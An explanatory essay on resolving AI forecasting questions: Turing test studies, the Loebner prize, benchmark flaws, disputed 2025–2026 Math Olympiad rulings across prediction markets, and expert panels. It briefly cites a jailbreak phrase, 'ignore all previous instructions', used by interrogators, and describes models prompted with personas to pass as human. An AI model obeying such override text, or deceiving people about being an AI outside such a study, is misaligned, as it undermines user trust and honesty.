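The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a test with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which interrogators picked as the human 59% of the time. They again picked Llama 56% of the time, and they picked ELIZA 17% of the time.

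This is a good demonstration by the checklist's standards because the researchers didn't work for the developers, registered their hypotheses in advance, and published the transcripts. Other researchers reused 557 pairs of the conversations in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) to test whether language models can identify the machine. Nobody can rerun the headline result because GPT-4.5 is no longer available, but Llama's weights are public, so that half of the study can still be repeated.

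One trader in Manifold's Turing test market objected that people should never pick the AI as the human more than half the time, because they could do better by tossing a coin. This is a fair complaint about the interrogators. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time, so strictly speaking it was distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem to strangers, so if two real people competed, one might well win most of the time.

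### Why forecasters mostly didn't accept it

The two-hour test in Metaculus's general-AI question is eight times as long as the longer version of the study, and its judges set out to ask difficult questions. In the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen caution that skilled interrogators may have been more likely to try these tricks. Still, a judge who had two hours and knew these tricks would be much harder to fool than a student making small talk.

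Audio could also make the test harder. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, human judges were right about 73% of the time. This suggests that machines are easier to identify by voice than in text, though the result doesn't carry over exactly because the Metaculus test involves sending audio files rather than live speech.

Traders on Manifold's market, which requires a "high quality, adversarial" test, disagreed about what the result showed. One acknowledged that five minutes was much shorter than required, but bought Yes shares because they took the result as strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. Another expected the test to use AI experts as judges and people with science PhDs as the human competitors, with each interview lasting hours. A commenter on the forum post *Large language models pass the Turing test* also wanted stricter conditions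 before calling it a pass. In October 2025, about seven months after the preprint, Metaculus' question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was still open, with an estimate of May 2029.

The buyer and the sceptics could both be right. The study should have raised forecasters' probability that a system could pass the long test, but it was not that test.

The easier Metaculus question is a closer call. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted GPT-4.5's result as meeting the question's Turing test condition, which left only the Atari game. Metaculus administrators had earlier said they read the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in old contest transcripts had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. On that reading,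 a study with untrained participants wouldn't be enough.

### A prize that no longer exists

The condition refers to the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post, describes the format of the 2018 final. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver, and none ever did. The post calls this the hardest of the question's four conditions because it was the only one with an opponent, a judge who could keep pressing on a weak point.

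The 2018 contest was the last in this format. In 2019 there were no human competitors, and members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs. The contest was then discontinued. When the Metaculus question opened in January 2020, one of its conditions was therefore tied to a test that no longer took place. The question can still resolve because its terms allow an equivalent test, but somebody has to organize one and persuade the administrators that it is similar enough.

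A question about the prize itself had no such fallback. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* opened on 24 September 2021. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, but Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 27 October, so none of them received a score.

Chance would also have played a large part in the contest. Suppose a program imitates people perfectly, so that each judge picks it half the time, and that the final consists of four independent verdicts. The program needs at least two of them to win the silver medal. It would get none with probability 1/16 and exactly one with probability 4/16, so it would miss silver in 5 contests out of 16, or 31%. A program that fools each judge only 23% of the time, as ELIZA did in the five-minute study, would win silver in about 23% of contests. ELIZA would surely do worse against Loebner judges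 with 25 minutes each, but four verdicts are too few to reliably separate a perfect imitator from a poor one.

Lapsed prizes are only one reason a test might not happen. A trader on Manifold asked when the actual Turing tests would take place, and another replied that none seemed to be planned, apart from the one promised for 2029 to settle the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. Developers have little reason to run their own. They train their public models to say that they are AI systems and to refuse certain requests, so a judge could identify a model by asking for instructions for a chemical weapon and getting a refusal. One trader sold his shares because he expected leading models to be "heavily constrained to not appear human", which could delay a ruling by years.

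Jones and Bergen's results weaken this argument but don't refute it. In their tests, a written persona was enough to make a commercial model pose as a person for 15 minutes, with no retraining. A persona might not be enough against a judge who spent two hours probing for refusals, although the developer of a model with public weights can't stop other people from training the refusals out of it.

A system must also hide some of what it can do. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the 2018 Loebner contest, pointed out that knowing the exact population of Norway makes a witness seem less human. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were unusually accurate. The general-AI question requires a single system that can feign ignorance in conversation and also score 90% on an exam. Presumably the same model may receive different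 instructions for the two tasks, but this isn't stated in the criteria.

### How many passes make a system reliable?

The general-AI question requires a system "able to reliably pass" its Turing test but accepts a single demonstration, which is a very different standard.

Suppose a system passes 9 trials out of 10. Its observed success rate is 90%, but ten trials leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of trials, the 95% interval is

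(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 9 passes in 10 trials, this gives a pass rate of about 60% to 98%, so the system might fail anywhere from about 2% to 40% of the time.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 pass in 1 trial | 21% to 100% |
| 9 passes in 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 passes in 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 35 passes in 35 | 90% to 100% |
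| 90 passes in 100 | 83% to 94% |

To support a claim of 90% reliability with this method, a system would need 35 passes in a row. Requiring 35 two-hour Turing tests or 35 model Ferraris would be expensive, which is probably why the question's author settled for one. A Yes is therefore evidence that the system can do the task, but little evidence of how often it would succeed.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that nobody has selected only the successful ones. Jones and Bergen's design nearly meets these assumptions for GPT-4.5 with the persona, since each interrogator met it at most once. It won 185 of 254 games, which gives an interval of 67% to 78%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its success.

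A smaller study from September 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*, is less conclusive. A language model took a Turing test in Finnish, and judges identified it correctly in 17 of 36 games, got it wrong in 16 and couldn't decide in 3. The model met the criterion that the researchers had set in advance, and the 33 decided verdicts were split as evenly as possible. But 17 correct answers out of 33 fit any underlying accuracy from about 35% to 67%, so the judges may have been guessing, or they may have been able to identify the model about two times in three.

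### The car and the written tests

The criteria for the model Ferrari set no time limit and don't rule out months of practice on the same kit. They do require "general robotic capabilities, of the type able to" assemble the car, so an administrator could reasonably reject a robot that can assemble only that car. But the administrator would first need to see the robot attempt another task. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* uses the Metaculus tests as a starting point but omits the robotics one.

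The exam questions come from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. AI systems have already reached the required level on at least one reading. A separate Metaculus question on the same benchmark, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields of* (isinlor, 2020), resolved to 20 June 2025.

A score on MMLU is easy to check but harder to interpret. The questions and answers have been public since 2020, so a model may have seen them in training. Some of the official answers are also wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew all the correct answers would therefore lose marks, which leaves limited room above an average of 90%. The older requirement of 75%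 in every subject was strange for the same reason, since a system might have had to learn the mistakes to meet it.

Scores on APPS, the programming benchmark, can instead be too high, because a program counts as correct if it passes a set of test cases, and the tests can miss mistakes. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that when DeepMind's team examined 50 APPS problems that one of its models had apparently solved, 60% of the solutions were wrong. The model had made 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass. The Metaculus rule counts only the first answer, so the problem should be smaller there, but a score of 90% could still include some programs that don't work.

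Age is also a problem for both benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a staff member says that most benchmarks last only months before models saturate them, and very good ones perhaps a year or two. Developers then stop reporting scores on them, so the developer of a system that can hold the two-hour conversation and build the car may not have run APPS on it. This is the easiest gap to fill, because anyone with access to the model can download the problems and run them in an afternoon, although only the developer can do this if the model is internal.

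### When a system fails the test

GPT-4.5 would have been counted as failing the Turing test if Jones and Bergen had used only the short instructions. Interrogators picked it as the human 36% of the time with those instructions and 73% of the time when a few added paragraphs gave it a persona. The researchers chose that persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that the models can seem human but may not be able to work out for themselves what that takes.

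Jones and Bergen argue against counting the persona as human help, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. Their argument seems right for a question about what a system can do when people set it up well, but less convincing for a question about what it can do on its own initiative.

Software problems can also hide a model's ability. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in 2025, the medium setting scored 3%, against 60% for ordinary people, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The high-compute versions timed out or gave no answer on most tasks. The 3% is a real measurement of the medium setting, but the high-compute test didn't work, so it gives very little evidence about whether the model could have solved the puzzles with more time.

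A failed demonstration is weaker evidence than a successful one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 50% chance of being able to do a task. If it is capable, a poor prompt or a software fault will make it fail the test 40% of the time. If it isn't, it will still pass 2% of the time through luck or a loophole. After a pass, the chance that it is capable rises to 97%. After a failure, it falls only to 29%, because 20 of every 69 failures come from capable systems.

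A failure is stronger evidence when people have tried harder to avoid it. If several teams with good tools and a reason to succeed have all failed, the 40% in the example is much too high. Epoch AI's result is somewhere in between. A single bad prompt is unlikely to explain why six models missed the standard on every task, but all six were working to one organization's instructions and idea of good work.

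## Why did one Math Olympiad result produce different rulings?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high-school students. Contestants attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. At the 2025 contest in Australia, a gold medal took 35 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants won one, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). On 19 July, OpenAI announced that one of its experimental models had scored 35. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own system two days later. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth.

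Forecasters had been predicting since 2021 when an AI would win a gold medal, and the Math Olympiad result seemed to settle the question. One Manifold market resolved Yes within days, but another resolved No before the end of the month. In a million-dollar market on Polymarket, the last buyers paid 99.9 cents a share to bet that no AI had won gold.

### Who marked the answers?

OpenAI recruited three former IMO medalists to mark each proof independently and settled on a score only once all three agreed. Google had the Olympiad's coordinators mark its proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, then confirmed Google's 35 points in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

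Google's score therefore had better support, but the difference is smaller than it looks because OpenAI published its model's proofs, so any mathematician could check them for mistakes. However, outsiders can't easily tell a proof worth seven points from one worth six, because the IMO doesn't publish its marking schemes. The gold threshold was exactly 35, so losing one point on any of the five problems would have meant silver. Huawei's system scored 34, one point short of gold, according to a statement by Dolinar in the Chinese press that a trader posted on Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver (but not gold)*.

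The coordinators also marked only the answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether people helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. On those points the public could rely only on what Google and OpenAI said.

*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer who marked the students' papers, was harsher. It called any claim of "officially graded" AI solutions a misrepresentation at best, because consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from going through channels that all the officials endorse. Staff from one AI company, which the post doesn't name, had brought laptops to the celebration dinner and asked graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described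 his company's result as "officially graded and certified", but he had the president's confirmation.

The timing caused more bad feeling. OpenAI announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and the volunteer thought the students deserved the attention for much longer. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the AI companies, reported that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its officials on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part using Lean, a proof-checking language, but OpenAI declined because its model worked in ordinary prose. Brown said nobody offered a prose version. Hassabis said Google had waited at the board's request and then received permission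 to publish.

These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI wasn't at the meeting where the others agreed on a date. The dispute about manners is irrelevant to what the model could do. But because OpenAI stayed outside the official process, its proofs weren't officially marked, and resolvers were left with a developer statement and the published proofs.

### What Tao objected to

In a post just after the contest, Terence Tao, a mathematician who won IMO gold as a boy, argued against treating AI capability as a single quantity. He wrote that results can vary enormously with the resources and help a system receives and with how people report them.

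Tao asked readers to imagine changing the rules for a national team of six students. Their leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in an easier form, let them search the internet, or have all six work on one problem together. The leader might also give hints, submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that struggled to reach bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these changes. He declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method in advance.

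Some of this applied in July. OpenAI and Google both reported keeping to the students' time limits, and OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google said its model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. It said it had also given the model good solutions to earlier problems and general tips on Olympiad questions. This is a bit like letting the six students confer after some coaching, although human contestants get plenty of coaching too.

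*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepted Tao's objections as valid but said they mattered mainly for comparing models. It argued that nearly any high-school student given most of the same advantages would still score zero. That's a good reply if the question is whether any AI system can solve such problems, but it doesn't help much if the AI must solve them under the same conditions as the students. The markets differed on whether they required this.

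### When a forecaster's word settles it

Manifold's largest market on the subject came from a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In February 2022 Christiano published their forecasts of whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected a gold medal, but one would favour Yudkowsky, who gave it the higher probability. If his forecast was exactly 16%, against Christiano's 8%, he gains log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, over Christiano, equal to 100 points on Metaculus's baseline score. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, over Yudkowsky.

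The market would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged the success. One trader on Manifold complained that this favoured Yes. The complaint has some merit, because if each man had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a result, and they judged independently, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of them did.

Christiano reduced the uncertainty by explaining on Manifold how he would judge. He would concede if there was a "credible public announcement" that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough problems, with no partial credit. He expected a company to mark its own answers, and would accept its marks if they looked defensible. He also set some conditions:

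- The software, the computers and the choice of settings all had to be in place beforehand, and the company couldn't adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- The system could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
- The system had the students' four and a half hours a day. If a company wouldn't say how long a computing-heavy system had run, he would assume it had taken too long.
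- If the attempt came within a week of the contest, he would give the company the benefit of the doubt about adjustments. After that he would grow more suspicious.

A trader could use this list, which has no counterpart in the Metaculus clause, to check OpenAI's announcement almost line by line. The announcement came within the week and reported the required time limits and full marks on five problems. The list also addressed some of Tao's concerns in advance, though more leniently, since it allowed a system to pick its best proof.

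The price was 45% on 12 July and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A trader who had bet on Yes later reported a profit, so the market almost certainly resolved Yes. Manifold also ran a version for cash prizes but had already resolved it N/A by May 2025, so that resolution isn't a ruling on the Olympiad.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had made slightly different predictions. Yudkowsky had written of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might have covered an attempt in the autumn by a newer system. Manifold traders argued for months about whether such an attempt would count, until Christiano told them he would consider only the 2025 contest and systems built before it. After the July results, the difference no longer mattered.

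Two smaller markets also accepted the labs' results on fairly relaxed terms. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required "reliable publications" to report the result within a month of the contest. Axios reported it on 21 July, which points to Yes. Under the rule for Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, the AI "must win Gold in that particular Olympiad Competition", which is strict if read literally because the medals go to students. The market still resolved Yes for mathematics by 22 July, so its creator evidently considered a gold-level score enough.

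Even these rulings measure ability only roughly, because the gold threshold and the difficulty of the problems vary from year to year. In 2024 the threshold was 29 points, and Google's systems scored 28, although they took up to three days on some problems. The creator of Manifold's bronze-or-silver market was inclined not to count that result because it exceeded the time limit roughly fifteenfold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved, so the gold medal that settled the bets revealed little new ability.

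### When outsiders must be able to use the system

OpenAI and Google had tested models that the public couldn't use, so their results couldn't resolve Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) to Yes. The access condition was meant to be lenient. The public had to know about the model, and there had to be credible evidence that some people unconnected with its developer had been able to run it and produce the solutions. The creator resolved the market No on 29 July, citing tests by MathArena, which evaluates models on recent competitions. No public model came close to gold in those tests.

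One trader objected because two researchers had just reported solving five of the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled solutions repeatedly, and that people who know the answers can unintentionally steer a model towards them. In the extreme case, a prompt that contained the solutions would produce a perfect score. To test his ruling, he offered to pay Yes bettors double what they would have won if someone found a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems and then reached gold, or close to it, on the 2026 problems with the same models.

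The same experiment caused an argument on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which required the model to be public, or described in detail in a paper, before the contest began. Gemini 2.5 Pro met that condition, but the software that guided it through the problems was new. The argument was about whether the "model" counted as published in advance if the method wasn't. Traders put Yes at 6% in August.

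Metaculus had two questions with similar restrictions. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in October 2025, with an estimate of August 2026. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) had a median of December 2025 in March 2025, which had moved to July 2026 by October. Two AI systems had reached gold in between, but neither was publicly available and the next Olympiad was a year away, so the later median was not a sign that progress had slowed.

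### When the named source is inactive

The real-money markets, on Kalshi and Polymarket, both relied on outside organizations to determine the result. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* would resolve Yes if an AI had "won the gold medal" before 2026, as verified by the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize for mathematical AI. Polymarket's 2025 market named the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its sources, and would resolve Yes if either showed that an AI had won "the challenge/prize".

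The IMO Grand Challenge proposes testing AI on Olympiad problems. The AI receives each problem in Lean and must answer with a proof that Lean can check. It has the same time limit as the students but can use unlimited computing power. Its developers must open-source it before the first day of the contest. OpenAI's and Google's models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and neither company had released its model.

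In *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread on the challenge's forum, Thaman (2025) called Google's result very impressive but thought it didn't qualify because the model was proprietary. Another member suggested relaxing the rules, now that AI companies were working with the Olympiad. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the committee, wrote that the challenge's intent was "absolutely" to require open-source methods and theorem provers such as Lean.

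A more basic problem was whether anyone was in a position to declare a winner. The rules were "only a preliminary proposal", according to the Grand Challenge's page. Lacker (2020), in *Current status*, asked on the forum how the project was going. When someone revived the thread in January 2023, more than a year before the earliest prices on Kalshi's chart, Buzzard wrote that as far as he knew the committee wasn't active. In the same thread Daniel Selsam, who created the challenge, wrote that formal proof had become "the underdog", because it needed a lot of human work while language models were improving anyway. He was right, so the 2025 gold-level results fell outside the rules he had written.

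The AIMO Prize was active, but it awards its $5 million only to the first AI model that enters an AIMO-approved competition and performs at IMO gold standard, according to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*. Entrants must also share their work publicly. The prize runs independently of both the Olympiad and the Grand Challenge, so the IMO's confirmation of Google's score came from neither of the sources on Polymarket's list.

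In September 2025, two months after the announcements, Polymarket opened *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition*, a market on whether several AI milestones would all fail to happen by the end of the year. The milestones included "AI wins IMO gold medal", although that year's Olympiad was already over. Traders ended up paying 99.9 cents for the outcome in which none of the milestones happened.

The table gives the markets and questions side by side. Ṁ stands for mana, Manifold's play money.

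| Question | Deciding condition | Size | Outcome or last known forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Yudkowsky and Christiano | Either forecaster acknowledges success | Ṁ5 million (July 2025) | Almost certainly Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 contest | "Reliable publications" report it within a month | Ṁ250,000 (July 2025) | 44% on 1 July; the later results point to Yes |
| Manifold, several Olympiads | AI "must win Gold" | Ṁ1,556 (July 2025) | Yes by 22 July 2025 |
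| Manifold, publicly accessible | People outside the lab can run it | Ṁ10,000 (July 2025) | No on 29 July 2025 |
| Manifold, published beforehand | Model public or described before the contest | Ṁ1,932 (August 2025) | 6% in August 2025 |
| Polymarket, 2025 | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a win | $1 million | Yes at 0.1 cents in the last trades, so almost certainly No |
| Kalshi, 2025 | Grand Challenge Committee and XTX verify a win | $88,019 (spring 2025) | About 30% in spring 2025; the same obstacles point to No |
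| Metaculus, open-source | An "open-source AI" | 296 forecasters | Open in October 2025 |
| Metaculus, publicly available | A "publicly-available LLM" | 28 forecasters | Open in October 2025 |

### Were the stricter rules mistaken?

As far as anyone could tell, the Yes rulings matched what AI systems could do in July 2025. The question about public access was a different one, and No was correct because people outside the labs could not yet get a gold-level performance from a model without helping it. The Metaculus questions also remained open, for a reason stated in their titles.

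Polymarket's and Kalshi's markets had titles about a medal, but their resolution sources concerned a challenge and a prize. Yudkowsky had foreseen this problem in the original exchange with Christiano, where he called the Grand Challenge's open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could get a true prediction judged false.

The mismatch also affected prices before the contest. In spring 2025 a trader on Manifold's market about the 2025 contest noticed that it stood at about 70%, while the real-money markets were at about 30%. Another trader guessed at the time that the money markets were probably about open-source AI. Anyone who overlooked that difference could have made a losing trade. If all the markets had used dollars, a No share on Manifold and a Yes share on a real-money market would have cost about 30 cents each. If both markets had been about the same event, exactly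 one of the shares would have paid a dollar, for a guaranteed profit of about 40 cents. But the July results pointed to Yes on Manifold and No on the others, so both shares would have been worthless.

Still, there are good reasons for a stricter rule. Olympiad solutions appear online almost immediately, but a model released before the exam can't have trained on them. If the model is also open, other people can rerun it to check whether it needed help or luck. Joseph Myers, a regular on the Grand Challenge forum, argued in 2023 that entrants should also declare themselves in advance, so that companies couldn't announce their successes and hide their failures. That would have addressed Tao's point about teams that silently withdraw. None of the July announcements offered all these safeguards.

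A forecaster may also care more about when people can use a capability than about when a lab first achieves it. A teacher wondering when students will be able to get Olympiad proofs from a chatbot has little use for news about a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release for months. And when real money is at stake, it is sensible to want an outside body to decide, as long as it still operates and is deciding the same question.

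### The perfect scores of 2026

The next year's results could not be discounted on the grounds that AI had only just reached the threshold. At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media firm Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42 for their AI systems. Official IMO graders verified both scores, according to the commentary on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, and no human intervened after the problems came out. Analysts also reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI and Anthropic in independent tests.

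Polymarket opened this market in November 2025 with the same two sources as before. In June 2026, about a month before the contest, a Yes share cost 82 cents. On 23 August, it cost between 15 and 22 cents. The implied probability of an AI gold medal had fallen by at least 60 percentage points, even though AI systems had earned perfect scores.

Few people set those prices. Trading totalled only $10,014, and a single trader took the No side of many of the June deals. Still, the rules offer a plausible reason for the fall. Polymarket's commentary attributed it to the difference between a high score and a formal win, since the Olympiad admits only human students and no AI had registered as a contestant. The named sources were another obstacle, because marks from IMO graders are not an award from the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize. The market was still open in August and could reach Yes by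 31 December in two ways. The AIMO Prize could declare a winner, or the resolver could decide that a perfect score counts as a gold medal even without a declared winner.

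## How does a panel decide, and how reliable is a majority vote?

The last route in the Metaculus clause is a vote by the question's author and, in the wording that Manifold copied, "two AI experts chosen in good faith by him". Any two of the three can resolve the question.

The clause doesn't set a date for a vote, define who counts as an AI expert or provide a replacement for an author who has lost interest. Only a Yes vote resolves the question. After a No vote, it stays open and could be resolved by a demonstration, a statement or, since the clause doesn't rule it out, another vote. Repeated votes would increase the chance of a wrong Yes. If three panels each had a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an unqualified system, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 27% chance that at least one of them wrongly voted Yes.

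### Who appoints the members?

Metaculus has a more formal arrangement, the Resolution Council, for questions that it thinks could be among its top 1% in impact. The resolution criteria identify the council, which can be a single person, and Metaculus may replace a member who becomes unavailable. Forecasters therefore know whose judgement they are predicting, whereas on the general-AI question they know at most one of the three names.

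Any forecasting project could ask the AI Forecasting Resolution Council for a ruling by filling in a form, and the council would say within a week whether it could take the case. Parallel, the small company organising it, planned to start with at least five members from different organisations and research fields, all with technical training in AI. Members would decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote and wouldn't have to give reasons. Parallel expected each member to spend about three hours on a batch of questions. That may be enough to settle what a term means, but it's very little time to work out whether a system could pass a test that nobody has run.

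The Forecasting Research Institute mostly keeps its forecasters and its judges separate. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute resolves most questions from published data and consults outside experts when those data aren't available. For scores on the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, it uses Epoch AI's reports, and if there are none it consults at least three specialists in AI evaluation who aren't LEAP members.

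| Panel | Who picks the members | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus clause | The question's author, who is also a member | Two votes out of three |
| Metaculus Resolution Council | The criteria name them, and Metaculus picks replacements | The named person or group chooses the resolution that fits best |
| AI Forecasting Resolution Council | The organisers | Majority vote |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's committee | Each bettor fills one seat, and those two members pick a third | It sets the detailed rules and appoints three judges, who vote |
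| LEAP's outside experts | The Forecasting Research Institute | Majority of five on some questions, advice from at least three on others |

None of these panels appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI system has a particular capability. The general-AI question is still open, and the Kurzweil and Kapor bet runs until the end of 2029. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council set up a database for its verdicts but seems to have made no notable ruling, and Metaculus describes its own councils without citing a case. Any estimate of the panels' reliability therefore has to come from theory and from how experts behave elsewhere.

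### Tests that nobody ran

The organisers of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council wanted it to handle four kinds of question that ordinary criteria handle badly:

- **Counterfactual:** what would have happened if somebody had run a certain test?
- **Similarity:** if researchers move to a new benchmark, or a new version of a video game, how do results on it compare with the old ones?
- **Definition:** how much hard-coded knowledge can a program contain before it no longer counts as learning from scratch?
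- **Valuation:** how plausible will a research programme look to a given evaluator in three years?

Their example of a counterfactual is Othello. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at Othello purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go that way, and the same design would very plausibly have worked for Othello, but the organisers noted that nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello version. The prediction therefore fails under strict criteria. A careful forecaster in 2000 would have had to spend time guessing whether anyone would still care about Othello, when the more interesting question was how fast AI would improve. The organisers proposed instead asking experts whether, with more than 95% confidence, someone with 2020 technology and a fixed budget could have built the program.

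This would help with the general-AI question, where nobody has yet tested a system on assembling a Ferrari kit or holding a two-hour conversation. A panel could rule that a system would pass both tests. It could also rule on what a question's author meant. For example, a panel could have decided within a week whether the perfect Olympiad scores of 2026 counted as "gold", which Polymarket's traders had to guess.

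Under some proposals, a council would also supply numbers. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about the computing power needed to match the best results of April 2023 on a large set of benchmarks. Forecasters predict how many times that amount will have halved by a later date, so a fall from 800 units to 100 would be three halvings. Nobody is likely to measure this for every benchmark, so the question resolves to the council's best estimate.

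Nobody can check a panel's counterfactual rulings, because the tests they describe were never run. An organiser could partly fix this by paying for a few of the missing tests, picked at random after the panel has voted. If the panel ruled that a system would score 90% on a programming benchmark and the system then scored 70%, forecasters would know to trust the panel's other rulings less.

### Twenty-four hours of interviews

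Kurzweil and Kapor's bet has the most detailed procedure of these designs. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity the winner chooses. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet and fills any committee seat that the bettors can't fill.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on a three-member committee or send someone in their place, and those two members choose a third to represent a "middle ground" position. The committee then appoints three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Each trial has three stages:

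1. Every judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each of the three humans, for two hours apiece. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
2. Every judge decides whether each of the four is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
3. Every judge ranks the four from least human (1) to most human (4). The computer's median rank has to equal or exceed that of at least two of the humans.

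The computer must pass both the vote and the ranking. The judges only have to say who seems human, so they don't need an opinion about AGI. The committee's disagreements are limited to the rules of the test.

Even so, the result would depend a good deal on luck. If a computer imitated people so well that the judges' rankings were random, it would pass the ranking stage in only 56% of trials. A session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil's rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. In a three-trial session, this computer would have a 92% chance of passing the ranking stage if it needed to pass one trial, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The committee would have to choose the number, and should do so before anyone sees a result.

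Only the committee's own test counts, so weaker claims have not decided the bet. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman was widely reported to have passed a Turing test, but the Daily Dot pointed out that the conversations lasted five minutes and the program only needed to fool 30% of the judges. Kurzweil didn't claim victory and predicted a long period of dubious claims. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but that didn't decide the bet either.

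In October 2025, the forecast on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave a computer an 85% chance of passing the bet's test. An undated copy of the Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* showed 60%. The two can resolve differently because the market depends only on which bettor the Long Now Foundation announces as the winner. A trader on another Manifold market thought one of the men would most likely concede without any test. If Kapor conceded and the foundation announced Kurzweil as the winner, the first Manifold market would resolve Yes even though no AI had completed the test.

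### What three votes add

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its individual members. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every member votes for the answer they believe. It also assumes that members make mistakes independently and that each is right with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority of an odd-sized panel is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member, and adding members lowers its accuracy further.

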